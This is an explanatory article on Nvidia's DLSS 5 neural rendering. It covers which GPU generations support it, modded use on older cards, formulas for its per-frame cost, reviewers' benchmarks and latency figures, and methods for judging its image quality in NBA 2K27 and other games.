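Nvidia designed DLSS 5 for the FP8 number format, according to TechSpot. RTX 50 and RTX 40 cards can calculate in FP8 directly. On RTX 30 and RTX 20 cards, the software has to convert the numbers first, and DLSS 5 ran at only a few frames per second. Modders therefore switched the network to FP16, which the Tensor Cores in the older cards can process. It then ran faster, but without the savings that FP8 provides.

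| Generation | Chip design | FP8 in hardware? | Official DLSS 5 support | Runs with a mod? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 50 | Blackwell | Yes | Since September 3 | Yes |
| RTX 40 | Ada Lovelace | Yes | Promised, without a date | Yes |
| RTX 30 | Ampere | No | Not promised | Yes, in FP16 |
| RTX 20 | Turing | No | Not promised | Yes, in FP16 |

Older cards are limited by speed as well as number format. The RTX 3090, one of the fastest RTX 30 cards, performs about as well as an RTX 5070 in many modern games. TechSpot found that the RTX 5070 could barely run the September version at acceptable frame rates, even with FP8. It concluded that leaving out the older generations makes sense if the feature wouldn't run well on them. The October model weakens this argument somewhat because it needs about half the time per frame, but an RTX 3090 would still have to run it in FP16.

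### The change of plan on RTX 40 cards

The RTX 40 Series differs because its chips support FP8. Nvidia at first said several times that DLSS 5 would work only on RTX 50 cards, according to Andermahr. It changed its position between the announcement on September 1 and the release two days later, saying that RTX 40 cards would get DLSS 5, but only after further speed improvements and once Nvidia had fully optimized it for the RTX 50 Series.

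Nvidia attributed the change to its progress on performance. Andermahr suspects that heavy criticism also played a part. TechSpot suggests that Nvidia may have planned DLSS 5 as an exclusive to sell RTX 50 cards, though it calls this speculation. It says this exclusivity became much harder to justify once mods showed that the older cards could run the network.

The mods show that DLSS 5 can run on RTX 40 cards, but not that every RTX 40 card would be fast enough. Nvidia's performance argument is plausible for the cheaper ones, since even the RTX 5060 struggles. It is much less convincing for the RTX 4090, which outperforms the RTX 5080 in many games. Nvidia supported the RTX 5080 from the first day, so it could have started with the fastest RTX 40 cards and added the others later.

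Reports in early September, including TweakTown's *DLSS 5 is officially coming to RTX 40 series GPUs* (2026), treated the promise of RTX 40 support as firm. Tom's Hardware expected it "soon" but had no date. In October, Nvidia released the faster model, the kind of improvement it had said must come before that support, but RTX 40 owners still had to wait. TechRadar's *'Half the GPU overhead' with 'comparable visual fidelity'* welcomed the new model but noted that gamers wanted DLSS 5 on more cards.

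GamesRadar+ caused some confusion in November by telling owners of both 40 and 50 Series cards to take note of the new games. Multiplayer.it and Donanım Günlüğü published platform lists for Hogwarts Legacy that include RTX 50 cards and laptops, RTX Spark and GeForce NOW Ultimate, but not RTX 40 cards. Nvidia had apparently not released RTX 40 support by early December. It never defined full optimization for the RTX 50 Series, so outsiders can't tell how close it is. Until RTX 40 support arrives, GeForce NOW is the official alternative for owners of those cards.

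### What a modded game can show

A mod uses Nvidia's real network, so it can show that a particular card can run DLSS 5 and roughly how long the pass takes. TechSpot found that this time depends mainly on the card and the output resolution, so a measurement from one game is useful for others. A mod can also show how the network changes pictures unlike those in the supported games, such as the neon-lit streets of Cyberpunk 2077.

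Speed comparisons can mislead, though, because some mods run DLSS 5 before upscaling, while TechSpot confirms that the official version runs it afterward. With 4K output and Super Resolution in Performance mode, such a mod gives the network 2.1 million pixels instead of 8.3 million, so it will look much faster than the official version on the same card. Running DLSS 5 first may also affect image quality, because Super Resolution then enlarges a picture that has already been altered. Tests with the leaked August file also predate the faster October model.

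Modded screenshots are even weaker evidence of what a studio would release. A studio can choose among several versions of the network, adjust the strength of the effect and use masks to protect parts of the frame. GamesRadar+ compares an unofficial version to a blanket laid over the artwork. If a mod makes a character in Kingdom Come: Deliverance II look ten years younger, it reveals a tendency of the network that the game's developers would have to deal with. They might reduce the effect, exclude faces or leave out DLSS 5. An attractive modded screenshot is equally weak evidence that a studio's version would look good, since the person who posted it may have chosen the best of many.

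Testers who have tried the mods mainly report low frame rates and, on 8GB cards, a shortage of memory. Club386 cites early tests of the leaked file in which a PC with an RTX 5080 fell from about 90 frames per second to 40. An unofficial DLL runs with the same permissions as the game, so any malware in a copy from an untrustworthy website would have those permissions too. An online game's anti-cheat software may mistake the changed file for a cheat and block the player's account. An update to the game or the driver can also stop the mod from working, and neither Nvidia nor the studio has to fix it.

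## Working out what it costs in frame rate

On a given card and at a given output resolution, DLSS 5 adds a nearly fixed number of milliseconds to every frame the game renders. One addition is therefore enough to predict its effect:

new frame time = old frame time + DLSS 5 processing time

In TechSpot's example, the launch version of DLSS 5 takes about 7.9 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 5090 at 4K. A game that runs at 120 frames per second without DLSS 5 takes 8.3 milliseconds per frame. Adding 7.9 makes 16.2 milliseconds, which is about 62 frames per second.

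The network's processing time adds to the game's rendering time because the same chip does both jobs, and the network can't start on a frame until the game has finished rendering it.

The percentage lost depends on the starting frame rate. On the same RTX 5090 at 4K, a game that starts at 60 frames per second drops to 41, a loss of 32 percent, while one that starts at 240 drops to 83, a loss of 65 percent.

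### The ceiling and the starting frame rate

Suppose the game could render its part of the frame in no time at all. The DLSS 5 pass would still take as long as before, so it sets a maximum frame rate:

ceiling = 1,000 ÷ processing time in milliseconds

For the RTX 5090 at 4K, the ceiling is 1,000 ÷ 7.9, or about 127 frames per second. The RTX 5070 Ti needs 17.0 milliseconds at 4K, so its ceiling is 59, and no graphics setting can take it to 60 at that resolution with the launch version.

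The same formula also works backward. At 60 frames per second, each frame has 16.7 milliseconds. On the RTX 5090, DLSS 5 uses 7.9 of them and leaves 8.8 for the game, so the game must run at about 114 frames per second before the player turns DLSS 5 on. In general:

starting frame rate needed = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 ÷ target frame rate − processing time)

The required starting frame rate rises steeply as the processing time approaches the limit. An RTX 5080 at 4K takes 13.7 milliseconds, which leaves the game only 3 milliseconds, and TechSpot puts the starting rate at 332 frames per second. An error of 0.05 milliseconds in the processing time would shift that result by about six, so the measurement only supports "well over 300".

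### TechSpot's launch test

TechSpot had one day to test DLSS 5 before its release, using an early-access copy of NBA 2K27 and Nvidia's driver. The testers ran seven desktop cards with DLSS 5 on and off, leaving Frame Generation disabled. They calculated DLSS 5's processing time by subtracting the frame time without it from the frame time with it. The ceilings in this table follow from those processing times.

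| Card | 1440p: processing time | 1440p: ceiling | 1440p: start needed for 60 | 4K: processing time | 4K: ceiling | 4K: start needed for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 3.6 ms | 278 | 77 | 7.9 ms | 127 | 114 |
| RTX 5080 | 6.1 ms | 164 | 95 | 13.7 ms | 73 | 332 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 7.8 ms | 128 | 113 | 17.0 ms | 59 | Impossible |
| RTX 5070 | 10.2 ms | 98 | 156 | 22.1 ms | 45 | Impossible |
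| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 387 | 31.1 ms | 32 | Impossible |
| RTX 5060 | 16.9 ms | 59 | Impossible | 37.8 ms | 26 | Impossible |
| RTX 5050 | 24.0 ms | 42 | Impossible | 53.1 ms | 19 | Impossible |

(1440p means 2,560 by 1,440 pixels.)

Subtracting frame times gives the right answer only if the graphics card limits the frame rate. The PC's main processor prepares each frame before the graphics card draws it, and because the two work in parallel, the slower one determines the frame rate. Suppose the processor needs 4.2 milliseconds per frame and the graphics card needs only 3. If DLSS 5 adds 3.6 milliseconds to the graphics card's work, the frame time rises from 4.2 to 6.6 milliseconds, an increase of only 2.4. NBA 2K27 also appears to stop at 240 frames per second, which hides some of the added time in the same way. TechSpot therefore switched some cards to DLAA to give them more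 work, and extrapolated the 1440p time for the RTX 5090. Players who use the formula should turn off Frame Generation and any frame-rate limit before they note their starting rate.

TechSpot measured these frame rates in NBA 2K27 with DLSS 5 on:

| Card | 1080p | 1440p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 182 | 134 | 76 |
| RTX 5080 | 142 | 102 | 53 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 126 | 86 | 44 |
| RTX 5070 | Just over 100 | 67 | 33 |
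| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 78 | 50 | Ruled out |
| RTX 5060 (Low preset) | 73 | 46 | 21 |
| RTX 5050 (Low preset) | Under 60 | 33 | Ruled out |

NBA 2K27 is easy to run, so its frame rate with DLSS 5 is higher than a more demanding game's would be. At 1440p, an RTX 5080 runs it at 221 frames per second without DLSS 5 and 102 with it. In a game that starts at 80, TechSpot estimates that the same card would drop to 54. The percentage loss would be smaller, about a third instead of more than half, but the game would feel slower. Many large single-player games with ray tracing start closer to 80 than to 221.

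### Pixels and Tensor Cores

Processing time closely follows the number of pixels in the output. A 4K picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 1440p picture, and DLSS 5 took 2.2 times as long at 4K on average. A 1080p picture has a quarter of the pixels of a 4K one, so a quarter of the 4K time is a reasonable estimate for 1080p. For the RTX 5050, that is about 13.3 milliseconds, so the card would have to run at almost 300 frames per second without DLSS 5 to reach 60 with it. In TechSpot's test, it ran at less than 240 without DLSS 5, even on the Low preset.

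The other quantity is the speed of the card's Tensor Cores. Nvidia rates the RTX 5080 at 2.4 times the AI computing speed of the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, and TechSpot found it about 2.3 times as fast at DLSS 5. Counting the cores gives a rougher prediction because it leaves out their clock speed and how quickly memory can supply them with data. Notebookcheck lists 680 Tensor Cores for the RTX 5090 and 336 for the RTX 5080, a ratio of 2.02, but the RTX 5090 finished the 4K pass only 1.73 times as fast.

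### Why lower settings and upscaling barely help

Players with a low frame rate usually turn down the graphics settings or switch on Super Resolution. Both reduce the time the game takes to render each frame, but they don't shorten the DLSS 5 pass, which runs after upscaling and has to process every output pixel.

TechSpot's results for the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB at 1440p show the effect clearly. The frame times here come from its frame rates:

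| | DLAA | Super Resolution (Quality) | Gain in frame rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 5 off | 129 fps (7.8 ms) | 165 fps (6.1 ms) | 28% | 1.7 ms |
| DLSS 5 on | 46 fps (21.7 ms) | 50 fps (20.0 ms) | 9% | 1.7 ms |

Upscaling saves 1.7 milliseconds per frame with or without DLSS 5, but that is over a fifth of the frame time without it and only a twelfth with it. Stronger upscaling brought no further gain. Lower graphics presets raised the RTX 5090's frame rate at 4K only slightly, from 76 to 78 frames per second on High and 85 on Low.

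Path tracing is also very demanding, but it runs at the game's render resolution, so upscaling reduces the work it requires. TechSpot says upscaling can often raise a path-traced game from 40 frames per second to more than 60. It concludes that with DLSS 5 on, a player who gets 40 frames per second at maximum settings can't reach 60 by changing any other setting.

Upscaling can still raise the frame rate with DLSS 5 on if the game's own rendering takes up most of each frame. For example, DLSS 5 lowers a path-traced game running at 4K on an RTX 5090 from 58 frames per second to 40, and the game's own rendering takes 17 of the 25 milliseconds per frame. If Super Resolution cuts those 17 milliseconds to 8.8, the game reaches 60 frames per second with DLSS 5 on. Upscaling does little for NBA 2K27 on a slow card, where DLSS 5 takes up most of each frame.

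*Modders have already figured out a way to boost DLSS 5 performance* (Andreadis, 2026) describes Neural Upstream, a mod that raises performance by more than 50 percent by running the DLSS 5 pass before Super Resolution instead of after it. The formula predicts a similar gain. In Quality mode, the game renders about 44 percent of the output pixels, so the pass on the RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p should shrink from 14.1 to about 6.3 milliseconds, which should raise the frame rate from 50 to about 82 frames per second. In the official version, the only way to give the network fewer pixels is to lower the output resolution, which looks blurry on a monitor with a higher native resolution.

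### Other tests of the launch version

Reviewers reported losses between 40 and 75 percent, which sounds like disagreement. Most of it disappears after conversion to milliseconds.

Notebookcheck's *First DLSS 5 game tested* summarizes measurements of NBA 2K27 by Digital Foundry, an outlet that analyzes game graphics. At 4K, DLSS 5 cut the frame rate of Digital Foundry's RTX 5090 from 128.4 to 62.7 frames per second, a loss of 51 percent. TechSpot's fell from 192 to 76, a loss of 60 percent. The percentages differ because the two tests started from different frame rates, but the processing times are close, at 8.3 milliseconds for Digital Foundry and 7.9 for TechSpot. Digital Foundry's RTX 5080 lost 58 percent at 4K and barely stayed above 40 frames per second. That is a processing time of roughly 14 milliseconds, also close to TechSpot's figure.

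PC Gamer's *I've found DLSS 5 can slash frame rates by up to 73%* reports results from a PC with an RTX 5080. If the 73 percent loss occurred at 4K, TechSpot's figure of 13.7 milliseconds per frame would imply a fall from about 197 to 53 frames per second. That is close to the fall from 185 to 53 that TechSpot measured on the same card. DSOGaming found a loss of 50 to 60 percent on an RTX 5090, which also fits.

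Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* reports a drop from 240 to 150 frames per second on an RTX 5090 at 4K. But TechSpot's measurement implies that the card can't exceed 127 with DLSS 5 on, however fast the game runs without it. Frame Generation could explain the difference, because at its 2X setting only 75 of the 150 displayed frames would be rendered, which almost exactly matches TechSpot's result.

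Laptops need their own figures because a laptop chip is slower than the desktop card of the same name. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 laptop* tested a Lenovo Legion Pro 7. With Quality upscaling, turning on DLSS 5 lowered performance from 150 to 57 frames per second at 1440p, and from 105 to 28 on a 4K monitor. That means DLSS 5 added about 10.9 milliseconds per frame at 1440p and 26.2 at 4K. At 1440p, this expensive laptop ran DLSS 5 slightly slower than a desktop RTX 5070. Switching to Performance upscaling at 4K did not raise the frame rate, which was 27.5.

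### Power draw

DLSS 5 also makes the graphics card use more electricity. Andermahr tested nearly all the RTX 50 cards for the German site ComputerBase, found a clear rise in power draw, and described the effects on speed and power as very large. Club386's *Nvidia DLSS 5 tanks performance and guzzles power, according to GPU benchmarks* reports higher consumption on two models of RTX 5090, but those tests used the leaked file. Power draw probably rises because ordinary games make little use of the Tensor Cores, while DLSS 5 uses them for much of every frame.

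The most specific power figures come from a weak source, a forum user whose RTX 5090 ended up with a melted power connector. According to KOCPC, the card had drawn around 450 watts in games and reached 613.5 watts with DLSS 5. TweakTown's *User reports melted GeForce RTX 5090 power connector after testing DLSS 5* gives a range of about 575 to 613 watts. Nvidia rates the card at 575 watts. RTX 5090 connectors had melted before DLSS 5 existed, and nobody has confirmed what caused this one to melt. One case doesn't prove that DLSS 5 damages hardware, but the higher load is real and gives owners another reason to check that the connector is fully plugged in.

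### Reading Nvidia's 370 frames per second

Nvidia's launch charts show much higher frame rates than any of these tests because, as TechSpot points out, every chart used 6X Frame Generation. Nvidia advertised 370 frames per second for an RTX 5090 at 4K and 233 for an RTX 5080. Dividing by six gives about 62 and 39 rendered frames per second.

The same division works at 1440p, where Nvidia used Quality upscaling. TechSpot's measurements without Frame Generation stand alongside for comparison:

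| Card at 1440p | Nvidia's displayed rate | Divided by six | TechSpot, no Frame Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 594 | 99 | 134 |
| RTX 5080 | Just over 410 | 69 | 102 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 352 | 59 | 86 |
| RTX 5070 | 261 | 44 | 67 |

TechSpot's rates are higher because generating frames takes time too. On the RTX 5070 Ti, each rendered frame took 17.0 milliseconds in Nvidia's test and 11.6 in TechSpot's. Frame Generation probably accounts for most of the 5.4-millisecond difference, although the two tests may have used different scenes. The cards can therefore render faster with DLSS 5 than Nvidia's charts suggest, but the game will feel slower than the frame rates in those charts suggest.

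The displayed frame rate is most misleading on the cheaper cards. TweakTown reported that an RTX 5060 exceeded 250 frames per second at 1080p in Nvidia's benchmarks. The exact figure was 258, of which the game rendered 43.

Nvidia's comparison of DLSS on and off doesn't isolate how much DLSS 5 lowers the frame rate, and its baseline differs between sources. The slide TechSpot saw gives 227 frames per second for native 4K with DLSS off, while Nvidia's advertising gives 240.

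### What inserted frames do for the controls

Inserted frames don't reflect new input from the player, and Frame Generation usually makes a game respond a little later. The card must render two frames before it can create others between them, so it holds the second one back while it displays the inserted frames.

Testers measure this delay as PC latency, the time between the PC receiving an input and sending the finished frame to the screen. Notebookcheck measured it on the RTX 5090 laptop with DLSS 5 and Quality upscaling. The rendered rates in this table are the displayed rates divided by the multiplier.

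| Frame Generation | 1440p: displayed | 1440p: rendered | 1440p: latency | 4K: displayed | 4K: rendered | 4K: latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 57 | 57 | Not given | 28 | 28 | Not given |
| 2X | 97 | 48 | 61 ms | 51 | 25 | 102 ms |
| 3X | 134 | 45 | 65 ms | 73 | 24 | 118 ms |
| 4X | 164 | 41 | 70 ms | 92 | 23 | 117 ms |
| 5X | 197 | 39 | 70 ms | 115 | 23 | 121 ms |
| 6X | 217 | 36 | 75 ms | 131 | 22 | 127 ms |

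Going from 2X to 6X at 1440p more than doubles the displayed rate, but it reduces the rendered rate by a quarter and adds 14 milliseconds of latency. Each inserted frame takes this laptop about 2 milliseconds, so 6X multiplies the displayed rate by 3.8 rather than six. How quickly the game responds to the controls depends far more on the rendered rate than on the displayed rate. At 4K with 6X, the laptop displays 131 frames per second but takes 127 milliseconds to respond, while at 1440p with 2X it displays 97 and responds in less than half that time.

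Notebookcheck nevertheless found the input delay minimal during play, even at 6X. It was more concerned about brief stutters. At 1440p without Frame Generation, the "0.1% low", roughly the frame rate during the slowest thousandth of the frames, was 26 frames per second. However, each test run lasted about 30 seconds, or about 1,700 frames at 57 frames per second, so the 0.1% low is based on one or two frames.

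A steady frame-rate counter can hide the cost of DLSS 5 altogether. Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop* used an Asus ROG Zephyrus G14 with an RTX 5070 Ti laptop chip:

| Scene | DLSS 5 | Frames per second | PC latency | Graphics chip in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Off | 110 | 36 ms | 92% |
| Menu | On | 30 | 102 ms | 97% |
| Gameplay, 6X Frame Generation | Off | 116 | 80 ms | 41% |
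| Gameplay, 6X Frame Generation | On | 115 | 111 ms | 86% |
| Replay | Off | 93 | 57 ms | 93% |
| Replay | On | 27 | 129 ms | 98% |

During gameplay, the frame rate was one frame per second lower with DLSS 5 on. This understates the extra work, because without DLSS 5 the graphics chip was busy only 41 percent of the time, so something else was limiting the frame rate, perhaps the refresh rate of the laptop's screen. With DLSS 5 on, the chip used most of its spare capacity, and latency rose by 31 milliseconds. In menus and replays, which ran without Frame Generation, the tester noticed the slowdown before looking at any data.

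Tom's Guide considers the extra delay acceptable in a basketball game played with a controller, but expects it to be more noticeable in games that need fast mouse and keyboard input. According to Notebookcheck's summary of the Digital Foundry test, Frame Generation works best when the rendered frame rate is already smooth, and DLSS 5 lowers that rate.

### The fivefold gain from March to September

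The launch version was already much faster than the one Nvidia first demonstrated. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect*, the network ran on a dedicated RTX 5090 in March. With two cards, the first can start on the next frame while the second processes the current one, so the frame rate depends on the slower card rather than on the sum of the two times. The launch version runs everything on one card and loses that advantage.

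Edward Liu, who directs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, says the team got DLSS 5 running on one card within two months and made it more than five times as fast by September. TweakTown's *DLSS 5's performance has improved by a factor of 5X*, which quotes Liu, attributes the gain to a smaller model, changes in training, and faster kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics chip). Nvidia concentrated this work on the RTX 50 Series.

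Nvidia gave no resolution or frame time for the fivefold figure, so testers can't verify it. If it applies to an RTX 5090 at 4K, the March model took about 40 milliseconds per frame, and even a card running only the model could have processed just 25 frames per second. Either the demonstration ran at a lower resolution or frame rate, or Nvidia measured the gain under other conditions.

### The October model

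Nvidia announced a faster model on October 13 and updated NBA 2K27 three days later. Nvidia says this smaller model takes half the processing time. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia multiplies this twofold gain by an earlier fivefold gain to get a tenfold gain since March. In November, a Polish headline about War Thunder described DLSS 5 as now running ten times faster, which almost certainly refers to the same total and not to another update.

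Halving the processing time doesn't double the frame rate, because the game's own rendering takes as long as before. In TechSpot's September test of the RTX 5090 at 4K, a frame took 13.2 milliseconds, of which DLSS 5 used 7.9 and the rest of the work 5.3:

- September: 5.3 + 7.9 = 13.2 ms, or 76 frames per second
- October, with half the processing time: 5.3 + 3.95 = 9.2 ms, or about 109 frames per second

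That is 1.43 times the old rate, close to the 1.4 that Nvidia claims for NBA 2K27. The gain depends on the share of frame time, s, that DLSS 5 took up before. The frame rate rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s/2), so a share of 60 percent gives 1.43. A slower game on the same card gains less. One that ran at 120 frames per second without DLSS 5 goes from 62 to 81 with it, a factor of 1.32.

In its October retest, TechSpot found the new model nearly twice as fast across the RTX 50 Series, so Nvidia's claim only slightly overstates the speedup. If "nearly twice" means 1.9 times, the RTX 5090 in the example would run at 106 frames per second, a gain of 1.40 times. TechSpot now considered the RTX 5050 playable at 1080p, with reservations, but still called the overall loss in frame rate significant.

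Modders saw larger gains. Tom's Hardware's *Official DLSS 5 running on unsupported games delivers up to 90% better* compares the new model with the file that leaked in August. Halving the processing time would raise the frame rate by 90 percent on its own only if DLSS 5 had taken up 95 percent of the frame time. That is possible on a slow card with an old game. Otherwise, the leaked file must have been slower than the September release.

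The next table repeats the earlier calculation using exactly half of TechSpot's September times. The real improvement is slightly smaller, so the true requirements are slightly higher.

| Card | 1440p: start needed for 60, September | 1440p: October (estimate) | 4K: September | 4K: October (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 77 | 67 | 114 | 79 |
| RTX 5080 | 95 | 73 | 332 | 102 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 113 | 78 | Impossible | 122 |
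| RTX 5070 | 156 | 86 | Impossible | 178 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 387 | 104 | Impossible | About 900 |
| RTX 5060 | Impossible | 122 | Impossible | Impossible |
| RTX 5050 | Impossible | 214 | Impossible | Impossible |

The update makes the biggest practical difference to cards that were close to their limit. An RTX 5080 owner with a 4K screen used to need an unrealistic 332 frames per second and now needs about 102, which many games can reach with upscaling. The RTX 5060 Ti 16GB is now plausible for 1440p but still too slow for 4K, where the pass alone takes about 15.6 of each frame's 16.7 milliseconds.

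Nvidia released a beta of a faster Frame Generation mode along with the new model, which should reduce the separate processing time for inserted frames. At launch, it said it was working on further optimizations, so these estimates may also become outdated. After any update, players of NBA 2K27 can check their own PC by turning Frame Generation off and noting the frame rate before and after pressing F9 in the same scene. Converting both frame rates to milliseconds per frame and subtracting gives the current processing time, as long as neither the processor nor a frame-rate limit is holding the game back.

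## Judging the picture

Reviewers who tried DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 mostly agree that faces and skin look better in close-ups, and that the difference shrinks when the camera pulls back for ordinary play. They disagree about whether the change is worth having. Their evidence is mostly screenshots and impressions, but anyone with the game and a supported card can press F9 to turn DLSS 5 on and off and compare both the picture and the frame rate.

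### Setting up a fair comparison

A paused replay is the best place to start, since the athletes, lights and camera stay fixed while F9 turns DLSS 5 on and off. Testers should keep the output resolution, graphics preset and Super Resolution mode the same. Frame Generation should be off, because otherwise a fault could come from either feature. Testers should note the date of each screenshot, since NBA 2K27 switched to a new model on October 16.

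It is better to take three captures than two, with DLSS 5 off, on, and off again. Even a paused picture can vary a little, for example because ray tracing leaves slightly different speckles in each frame. Suppose the brightness of an athlete's cheek, on a scale from 0 to 255, is 120, then 131, then 121. The cheek varies by one without DLSS 5, so nearly all of the increase comes from the network. If the last value were 130, something else in the scene must have changed, and the tester would have to start again. It also helps to wait a second or two after each switch, because the network uses earlier frames and has none when it starts.

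Notebookcheck advises readers to open its NBA 2K27 screenshots at full resolution because compression hides some of the finer changes, and DSOGaming recommends a monitor or TV instead of a phone. A phone held upright might show a 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot across 1,080 pixels, so each pixel on the phone averages about 13 pixels of the original, or about 51 when two screenshots share the width side by side. That averaging can remove small details, such as a thin shadow along a collar.

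Online video loses even more. Uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames per second takes about 12 gigabits per second, so a site that streams it at 30 megabits per second has to shrink it 400-fold. Faint, fine texture such as skin pores is usually among the first things lost.

### What each check can reveal

| Possible fault | Where to look | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed face | Paused close-ups from several angles | The corners of the eyes or mouth have moved, or a wrinkle appears that the game's model lacks |
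| Shifted color | A jersey beside the white number printed on it | The ratio between the two brightnesses changes |
| Lost or invented detail | Lettering, tattoos, stitching, hair | The detail differs from what the game shows when the camera moves closer |
| Wrong reflection | The polished court | The reflection matches nothing in the arena |
| Flicker | Video of a scene with little movement | A patch of skin brightens and darkens only with DLSS 5 on |
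| Smearing | An arm or ball crossing the crowd, one frame at a time | A trail follows the moving object only with DLSS 5 on |

Color is hard to judge by eye because DLSS 5 is supposed to change the lighting, and a jersey in brighter light looks different anyway. The formula for matte surfaces (brightness = albedo × incoming light) offers a way around this. A jersey and the number printed on it receive nearly the same light, so the light cancels out in a division:

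jersey brightness ÷ number brightness = jersey albedo ÷ number albedo

Suppose that with DLSS 5 off, the jersey measures 0.30 in one color channel and the number on it measures 0.75, a ratio of 0.4. If they measure 0.36 and 0.90 with DLSS 5 on, the ratio is the same and only the light has changed. If they measure 0.45 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.5 and the network has changed the cloth. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, so a tester has to convert the values to a linear scale before calculating the ratios. The game's color grading still adds some error, so only large shifts in the ratio are meaningful.

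Tom's Guide saw crisper stitching with DLSS 5 on Jalen Brunson's jersey and on a couch in a cutscene. The network may have brought out the game's own texture, or it may have added plausible stitches that weren't there. A tester can check by turning DLSS 5 off, moving the camera in until the game's texture is clearly visible, and comparing the direction and spacing of its stitches with those in the DLSS 5 image. Tattoos and lettering are even better for this test because a wrong letter is clearly an error.

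### Checking the picture in motion

Nvidia says it trained the network for stability from frame to frame, and only video can test that. In a preview that Nvidia arranged, PC Gamer watched fast play for ghosting and for faces that change shape. A tester can also put a number on flicker by following one patch of the picture through a recording:

flicker = average change in the patch's brightness from one frame to the next

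The change between frames should be measured at the same frame rate with DLSS 5 on and off. In TechSpot's launch test, an RTX 5090 at 4K rendered 192 frames per second without DLSS 5 and 76 with it. At those rates, an arm moving at the same speed travels about 2.5 times as far between frames with DLSS 5 on, which raises the measured change even if the network adds no flicker. Limiting both recordings to 60 frames per second removes that difference. Blurring the picture also lowers the measured change, so a low score doesn't prove that the picture is good.

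### What reviewers found in NBA 2K27

These reviewers looked at the picture as well as the frame rate. Killian (2026) wrote the HotHardware review, *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested*. The other reviewers appeared in earlier sections.

| Reviewer | PC | What the reviewer compared |
|---|---|---|
| Andermahr | RTX 50 cards | Several pairs of videos and screenshots |
| DSOGaming | RTX 5090 | Replays, plus close and mid-distance cameras during play |
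| Engadget | RTX 5090 at 4K | A few hours of play, from close-ups to the overhead view |
| Killian | RTX 50 Series | A few hours of image and speed tests |
| Notebookcheck | RTX 5090 laptop | Screenshots and a repeated 30-second stretch of play |
| Tom's Guide | RTX 5070 Ti laptop | Pairs of screenshots, plus play with 6X Frame Generation |
| PC Gamer | RTX 5080 | An image comparison alongside speed tests |

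The reviewers agree that DLSS 5 improves close-ups. Engadget said the athletes looked almost like plastic mannequins without it, and DSOGaming also called them plastic. Both found the skin more convincing with DLSS 5 on. Andermahr reported that faces benefit most and called the overall improvement a big leap. Tom's Guide singled out fine skin detail and the way sweat catches the stadium lights. Killian called the photorealism incredible but warned that DLSS 5 is at an early stage.

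During ordinary play, the gain is much smaller. Andermahr found the differences rather minor, and Engadget saw no major benefit in the overhead view. DSOGaming agreed about the players but thought the crowd improved a lot, because the spectators look flat without DLSS 5. PC Gamer also liked the crowd at the preview, where DLSS 5 had turned crude models into passable spectators. Engadget noticed only slightly more nuanced lighting on the distant spectators.

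The size of a face on the screen explains much of this. Suppose an athlete is 400 pixels tall on a 4K screen during play. The head is about an eighth of that height, or 50 pixels, and a shadow one centimeter deep under the nose is 2 pixels deep. In a replay where the head is 1,000 pixels tall, the same shadow is 40 pixels deep. The DLSS 5 pass takes about as long in both cases, so it slows the game about as much at the distance where players see the least benefit.

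None of the three reviewers who commented on visible errors found any. Andermahr reports no graphics errors, Notebookcheck noticed no artifacts, and Tom's Guide saw no ghosting or "fizzing" around fine textures such as hair. This is fairly good evidence that faults are uncommon in this game, but it can't rule out occasional ones. If a tester checks 30 randomly chosen clips and all are clean, faults could still occur in almost one clip in ten (at the 95 percent confidence level). And Notebookcheck repeated its 30-second stretch mainly to measure speed, rather than to look for faults.

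Digital Foundry also tested NBA 2K27, but Notebookcheck's summary covers frame rates and includes one comparison image, with no verdict on image quality. In March, Digital Foundry found that the demo version sometimes got reflections wrong, according to another Notebookcheck report. TechSpot left image quality out of its September test.

Engadget raises the suspicion, without evidence, that 2K may have left the original models a little unfinished so that DLSS 5 would look better beside them. This would affect every one of these comparisons. A tester could look into it by comparing NBA 2K27 without DLSS 5 to the previous year's game, using the same athletes and a similar camera. If skin looked better in the older game, part of the improvement from pressing F9 would come from the weaker original models.

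### Hogwarts Legacy and the later games

The evidence on Hogwarts Legacy is thinner. Tom's Hardware saw it among five games at Nvidia's March preview and judged that DLSS 5 clearly improved modern games with detailed enough models and textures. Janczak (2026), in *NVIDIA przykręca DLSS 5. Twarze bliższe oryginałowi*, found Nvidia's October footage much calmer than the March demonstration, with faces closer to the originals. Tagliaferri, in *Nvidia porta il DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy con un nuovo modello*, reported that some viewers now found the difference almost invisible. Those October reactions came about three weeks before players could try the feature, so they rest on material Nvidia chose.

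Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy looks surprisingly subtle* gave a similar verdict when the update arrived in November. That verdict fits what reviewers saw while playing NBA 2K27, but it is much weaker evidence than matched captures. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of Hogwarts Legacy, War Thunder or Where Winds Meet with DLSS 5 on and off by early December.

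War Thunder would add something new, because its players look mostly at vehicles and landscapes. A tank 7 meters long and 2 kilometers away is about 10 pixels wide on a 4K screen with a 70-degree view. If the network softened those pixels or treated them as a bush, a player could miss an enemy. A test of War Thunder should compare small, distant targets as well as the shine on nearby armor.

### Scanned athletes and invented characters

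The athletes in NBA 2K27 are real people, so a tester can compare them with photographs and see, for example, whether DLSS 5 has given Victor Wembanyama a different nose. Face-recognition software could make the check more systematic. It turns a face into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how alike the faces are. A tester could measure the distance between the game's face and a set of photographs, with DLSS 5 on and off. But developers train such software to ignore lighting, so it would detect a changed identity but wouldn't measure most of what DLSS 5 is meant to improve.

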